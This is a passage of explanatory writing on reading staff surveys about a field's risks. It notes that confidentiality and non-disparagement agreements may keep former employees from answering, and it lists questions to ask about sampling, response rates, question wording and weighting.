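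Former staff may also worry about what they are allowed to say. Their duty to protect trade secrets usually continues after they leave, and people who have held a security clearance must keep protecting classified information. Some have signed agreements not to criticise their former employer, as people leaving OpenAI once did. Laws that protect whistleblowers mostly cover reports to regulators and other authorities, not to pollsters.

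A careful questionnaire can avoid much of this difficulty. An engineer can usually put the chance of a serious accident at 5% without revealing anything about a particular valve. The company could also promise in writing not to treat survey answers as a breach of any agreement. If it refuses, former staff have a reason to keep quiet, and a low response rate among them is not evidence that they are content.

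### Reading a published staff survey

These questions are worth asking about any survey that claims to report what a field's own people think of its risks:

- Who was on the list, and on what date? If it covered current staff only, look for the number who had left in the previous few years.
- How many people received the survey, and how many answered each question? If the report gives only the number of replies, nobody can calculate the bounds.
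- What exactly did the pollster ask? Support for a technology, high hopes for it and low estimates of its danger are three different things.
- Who ran the survey, and could the employer have traced an answer to a person?
- Were the respondents mostly new? In a fast-growing company, the answers may largely reflect whom it has hired.
- Did anyone ask the leavers the same question? If so, check whether the researchers chose them at random or they volunteered.
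- If the results were weighted, did the weights include how worried people had been before anyone left?
- How worried would the missing people have to be to change the conclusion? If the answer is "slightly more than those who replied", the survey hasn't settled much.
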